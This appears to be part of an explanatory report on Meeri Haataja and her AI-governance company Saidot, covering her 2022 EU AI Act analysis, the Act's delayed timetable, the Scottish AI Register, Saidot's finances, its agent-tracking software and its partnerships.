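Haataja had a commercial interest in the request about small companies. The paper argues that they would probably benefit more from "technological compliance tools" than from occasional advice by authorities, and Saidot was developing such tools. Her byline identifies her as Saidot's CEO and co-founder, but the paper does not discuss the company's products. The argument may still be right, since a small company without a legal department could use software that shows it what to document. But the paper offers no evidence comparing the two kinds of help.

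### What they defended, and the question of complaints

Haataja and Bryson thought critics had neglected the draft's proportionality, the principle that duties should match the risk. They wanted to keep self-assessment for most high-risk systems, and the adopted Act keeps it. The Act also exempts some systems in uses it lists as high-risk if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

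They also defended the decision to hold both providers and deployers accountable for a system, arguing that no end user can judge a complex product alone. They noted that 60% of organisations in a Commission survey said they bought AI as ready-made software or systems, so a deployer depends on what its supplier discloses. They expected the compulsory instructions for use to become part of contracts between the two. The final Act kept this division and also required providers and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information they share. It did not adopt a smaller proposal to require input data specifications in every set of instructions, so providers still include them only "when appropriate".

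The third idea was a public EU database of high-risk systems, which Haataja and Bryson called a "golden secret" of the proposal. They expected journalists, researchers and competitors to use it to scrutinise providers, at little extra cost because the information would already exist for the conformity assessment. The Act kept the database and, unlike the draft, requires public authorities to register their use of listed high-risk systems. However, entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, so the database will have the same gap on policing that critics found in the city registers. Haataja and Bryson also wanted it to accept voluntary entries for all AI systems, which the Act does not provide for.

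The adopted law departed from their view on individual complaints. The draft gave people no way to complain to an authority about an AI system, and the two found this "logical" because end users lack the information and technical skill to judge whether a system conforms to the law. They preferred to make providers, deployers and authorities responsible for monitoring, with feedback channels for end users. Article 85 of the adopted Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

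Their argument was weak. A person who complains only has to give the authority a reason to look, not prove that a system breaks the law. The paper also lists, among the benefits of the database, that end users could verify whether the systems they deal with comply with the law, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they lack the means to evaluate this. Still, the right in the Act is limited. Authorities must take complaints into account in their surveillance work, but complainants are not guaranteed a decision under the Act.

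### The delayed timetable

The high-risk rules that Haataja and Bryson discussed in 2022 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July, less than a week before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

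- **2 December 2027:** rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and education, 16 months later than planned
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, 12 months later than planned

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. Only harmonised standards provide this presumption, so IEEE's CertifAIEd mark cannot replace them.

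The delay matters for Haataja and Bryson's defence of self-assessment because most of the standards it relied on do not exist yet. They expected interpretations of requirements as broad as the Act's to vary widely, and they counted on standards written by experts from many fields to make providers' own checks more reliable. They had also written that no provider or deployer should "use missing standards as an excuse" for poor documentation, and advised organisations to adopt the proposed practices gradually. The postponement gives organisations more time to do that but removes the legal pressure to start now.

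## What is Saidot today, and what is her role in it?

Haataja is still chief executive of Saidot, which now sells software that businesses and governments use to track their AI systems, the systems' risks and the laws that apply to them. Much of the product concerns the EU AI Act, so the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems removed one reason for customers to buy it soon.

The main change since the first city registers is who reads the records. Helsinki and Amsterdam published theirs for residents, but the current product mainly serves people inside the customer's organisation. The OECD's *Saidot*, an entry in an international catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists developers, product owners and deployers as its main users, and adds that legal, compliance and purchasing teams like it. The wording is promotional and probably came from the company. Customers can still export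 a transparency report for outsiders, but they decide whether to publish it.

### The Scottish AI Register

Saidot's work in Scotland combined a public register with a tool for officials. In March 2021 the Scottish Government promised an AI register as part of its national AI strategy. It looked for a supplier through CivTech, a programme in which companies compete to solve public-sector problems. Saidot won the work after a competitive first phase, and the register opened in March 2023, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Programme 8*. One aim was to give the public, including children, "understanding and agency" over how AI helps make decisions about them.

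The Scottish Government gave the costs in a freedom-of-information reply, *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*. The CivTech challenge cost £236,989 for exploration, design and delivery. Saidot may not have received all of this, since other companies may have taken part in the exploration phase. By the time of the reply, apparently in 2024, the government had paid another £97,320 for Saidot to manage, develop and maintain the site.

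Registration was voluntary at first, as in Amsterdam. The Scottish Government then announced in *Increasing AI transparency* that every public-sector project using AI would have to register, starting with its own departments. The law firm MFMac called the announcement recent in *Scotland's mandatory public sector AI register*, dated 8 April 2024. In a 2026 letter to the Scottish Parliament, the government confirmed that the requirement still applied. It is unclear how many public bodies comply.

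The government told the freedom-of-information requester that the register would also include a library of AI risks, policies and technical information for any public body considering AI, and would record the government's own data science projects. Work on the library began in 2023–24, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register*. Saidot sells a similar library to companies.

### Funding, revenue and staff

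In October 2023 Saidot raised €1.75 million in seed funding. Crowberry Capital, a venture capital firm based in Iceland and Denmark, and the Finnish firm Ventic together invested €1.5 million, EU-Startups reported. Business Finland, the state agency that funds innovation, added €250,000 through its programme for young innovative companies. Saidot planned to expand its European sales and build tools for evaluating generative AI systems. The coverage named the Scottish Government and the consultancy Deloitte as customers, without explaining what Deloitte used the software for.

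Saidot's filed accounts support the report of outside investment. *Tilinpäätös 1.1* (2024), the company's financial statements for 2023, shows that shareholders' equity received €1.6 million of new money that year, €100,000 more than the two firms reportedly invested. A €100,000 capital loan also disappeared from the balance sheet in 2023, so the lender probably converted it into shares.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
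|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €461,476 | €254,279 | €338,473 |
| Grants | €83,621 | €227,357 | €297,300 |
| Loss | €14,561 | €260,451 | €988,402 |
| Average staff | Not given | 6 | 12 |
| Cash at year end | €301,925 | €1,345,532 | €336,064 |

Revenue fell by 45% in 2023. The end of the Scottish development work may partly explain this, because the register opened that March and Saidot's spending on outside services fell from €156,841 to €26,497 that year. The accounts do not break down revenue by customer, so this explanation is only a guess.

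In 2024 the company spent the investment on growth. Average staff doubled and personnel costs rose from about €300,000 to €734,000. Revenue grew by a third but was still 27% below its 2022 level, and grants brought in almost as much as customers did. Vivicta's 2026 partnership announcement describes Saidot as "a European leader in AI governance". That description is hard to justify based on 2024 sales, though the company started earlier than most of its competitors.

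The loss also understates how fast Saidot was spending. The company recorded €573,566 of product development as an asset, which companies may do when they expect the work to earn money for several years, and charged only €282,622 of such costs to 2024. Its cash fell by just over €1 million that year, or about €84,000 a month. At that rate, the money left at the end of December would have lasted four months.

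Saidot was still in business well after that, so it must have cut its costs, increased its income or found new money, though it is unclear which. The auditor's report of June 2025 has no warning about the company's ability to continue. Tech.eu's *Saidot*, a page in a funding database, lists no investment round after October 2023, but grants and loans might not appear there.

### How the software handles an AI agent

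Saidot now calls its product "agent-first". An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with some independence, often by operating other software. The fullest account of the product is the company's own description in *Saidot Reviews*, a 2026 page on the software review site G2.

Suppose a telecom company builds an agent that answers billing questions and can issue small refunds. With the features Saidot describes, the process would go roughly like this:

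1. An employee records the agent in the Agent Catalogue. The record covers its purpose, how far it can act without approval, and the tools it can use, in this case the billing database and the refund function.
2. The employee links the agent to the language model it runs on and to any datasets it uses.
3. The software adds the known risks of that model to the agent's record. If one of them is a tendency to make up facts, the agent "inherits" it. The team then rates how likely each risk is and how much harm it could do.
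4. The team chooses controls, meaning measures that reduce a risk. It might require an employee to approve any refund above €50.
5. The software helps to classify the system under the EU AI Act and provides templates for the duties that follow. This agent would probably count as limited-risk, so the company stores evidence that it tells customers they are dealing with AI.
6. Some months later the model's risk profile changes, perhaps because researchers find that instructions hidden in a customer's message can manipulate it. The software updates the record of every agent that uses the model and prompts a review. The team decides whether to add a control, lower the refund limit or change the model.

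The last step depends on what Saidot calls its knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the links between them. If 40 agents run on the same model, the software can follow the links from the model to all 40. A company that kept its records in spreadsheets would have to find and edit each agent's record by hand.

The risks and controls come from a library that Saidot's experts maintain. In *Saidot*, a profile in the French trade association Numeum's directory of generative AI companies, the company says the library contains more than 260 risks, 620 controls and 110 policies. On G2, it also lists risk analyses of more than 100 AI models and products.

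These capabilities and numbers all come from Saidot, and the G2 page has no user reviews to compare them with. It is unknown how well the library's entries match the models' behaviour, or how often customers act on a change to an entry.

The design has some limits. An agent that nobody has recorded or imported gets no review, and a missing link leaves a model disconnected from the agents that depend on it. Inherited risks are also general, so someone still has to judge each case, with help from the fields for autonomy and tools. For example, a model that makes up facts is a bigger problem in an agent that issues refunds than in one that suggests titles for internal memos.

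Updating a record also does not change what the agent does, so the refunds continue until somebody acts on the review. According to Software Advice, a software directory, the platform uses data from running AI systems to trigger "real-time governance actions", which could shorten that delay. It is unclear from the directory's description whether these actions can stop an agent or only alert a person.

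### Partnerships with Microsoft and Vivicta

The software is useful only if its list of models is complete, and technical teams usually keep that list elsewhere. In November 2024 Saidot announced a connection to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. From December, customers could import models from their Azure registry into a new Model Catalogue, where they could assign each model an owner, add rules for its use and link it to risks, datasets and systems.

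Haataja said in the announcement that many data scientists struggle to connect their daily work on models with their organisation's wider risk and compliance processes. Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI products at Microsoft, said Saidot's platform helps enterprises and governments manage risk and compliance "with efficiency and high quality". Bird spoke as a partner in a joint announcement, so her praise is weak evidence of quality. The announcement doesn't mention any investment by Microsoft or give a number of customers. Saidot later extended the link to agents. CybersecTools' *Saidot AI Governance Platform*, another directory entry, describes a connection between the Agent Catalogue and Microsoft's service for running agents.

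The partnership with Vivicta (2026), a Nordic technology services company with more than 7,000 specialists, followed on 24 February 2026. It has three stages. Vivicta and Saidot first assess what a customer already has and help it set objectives, principles and responsibilities. They then register and audit its AI systems and connect Saidot's platform to its other software. After that they provide monitoring, support and advice.

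Saidot had 12 employees in 2024, so this is a practical way for it to reach large organisations, which often need both a tool and help changing how they work. It also makes Saidot depend partly on another company's sales staff and consultants. Neither company gave a price, a sales target or the name of a first customer.

### Haataja's position and recent statements

Haataja is Saidot's chief executive, according to the most recent dated source, AI Magazine's September 2026 list of ethical AI platforms. The magazine describes her IEEE posts as former, so she had left the chair of the certification programme by then. She was also on Saidot's board as of June 2025, when the 2024 accounts listed Veera Siivonen as its chair. Saidot's announcements from late 2024 call Siivonen a co-founder. In 2023 Haataja was also on the Safety Advisory Board of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, but it is unclear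 whether she still is.

Her most widely noticed public statement of these years was part of a publicity campaign. On 1 October 2024 Saidot announced that it had sent six-fingered gloves to people with influence over AI, a reference to image generators that gave people extra fingers. The sixth finger stood for risks that are easy to miss, and the company named biased results, copyright infringement and false information. Its general demand was for more openness and cooperation on AI safety, and it attached a particular message to each pair:

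- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, should align AI with human values by encouraging cooperation across the industry. Saidot also praised him for delaying the release of the video generator Sora.
- Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, should make sure that the EU AI Act works in practice without holding back innovation.
- Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, should ensure that the training data for AI models is "sustainably sourced".

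Other recipients of the gloves included the actress Scarlett Johansson, the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the heads of the AI company Hugging Face and the payments company Klarna. It is unknown whether any of them replied. The campaign was also advertising. TNW's *6-fingered gloves sent to Sam Altman and EU leaders* (2024) pointed out that Saidot recommended its own platform to the recipients.

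Haataja said people often compare AI to a "black box" with hidden risks, but that this is no "excuse for not solving the problems that are already well known". She and Bryson made a similar argument in 2022, when they said that missing standards do not excuse poor documentation. Her point also suits a product built around a library of known risks. Such a library is less help with risks that nobody has described yet, and Siivonen said in the same announcement that nobody can fully anticipate AI's effects.

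Her recent public comments on regulation are brief. Her Bluesky posts from January and February 2025 mostly share articles about AI policy with a one-line comment. When the British government was about to present its AI plan and pitch the country as less regulated than the EU, she called this a "familiar framing" and wanted to see what else the plan contained. She also read up on copyright under the EU AI Act while following the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In October 2023, she shared a report that the EU's negotiators thought a 24-month transition period was too long, and wrote, "This is major if it holds". The law kept 24 months for most of its rules.

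Haataja has said less in public about AI agents than Saidot's marketing might suggest. Her statements in the glove, Microsoft and Vivicta announcements do not mention agents, and Saidot's product descriptions do not attribute the "agent-first" idea to her. In the Vivicta announcement, she said the two companies would help customers "move from principles to practice" and build resilient AI that can grow with their needs.
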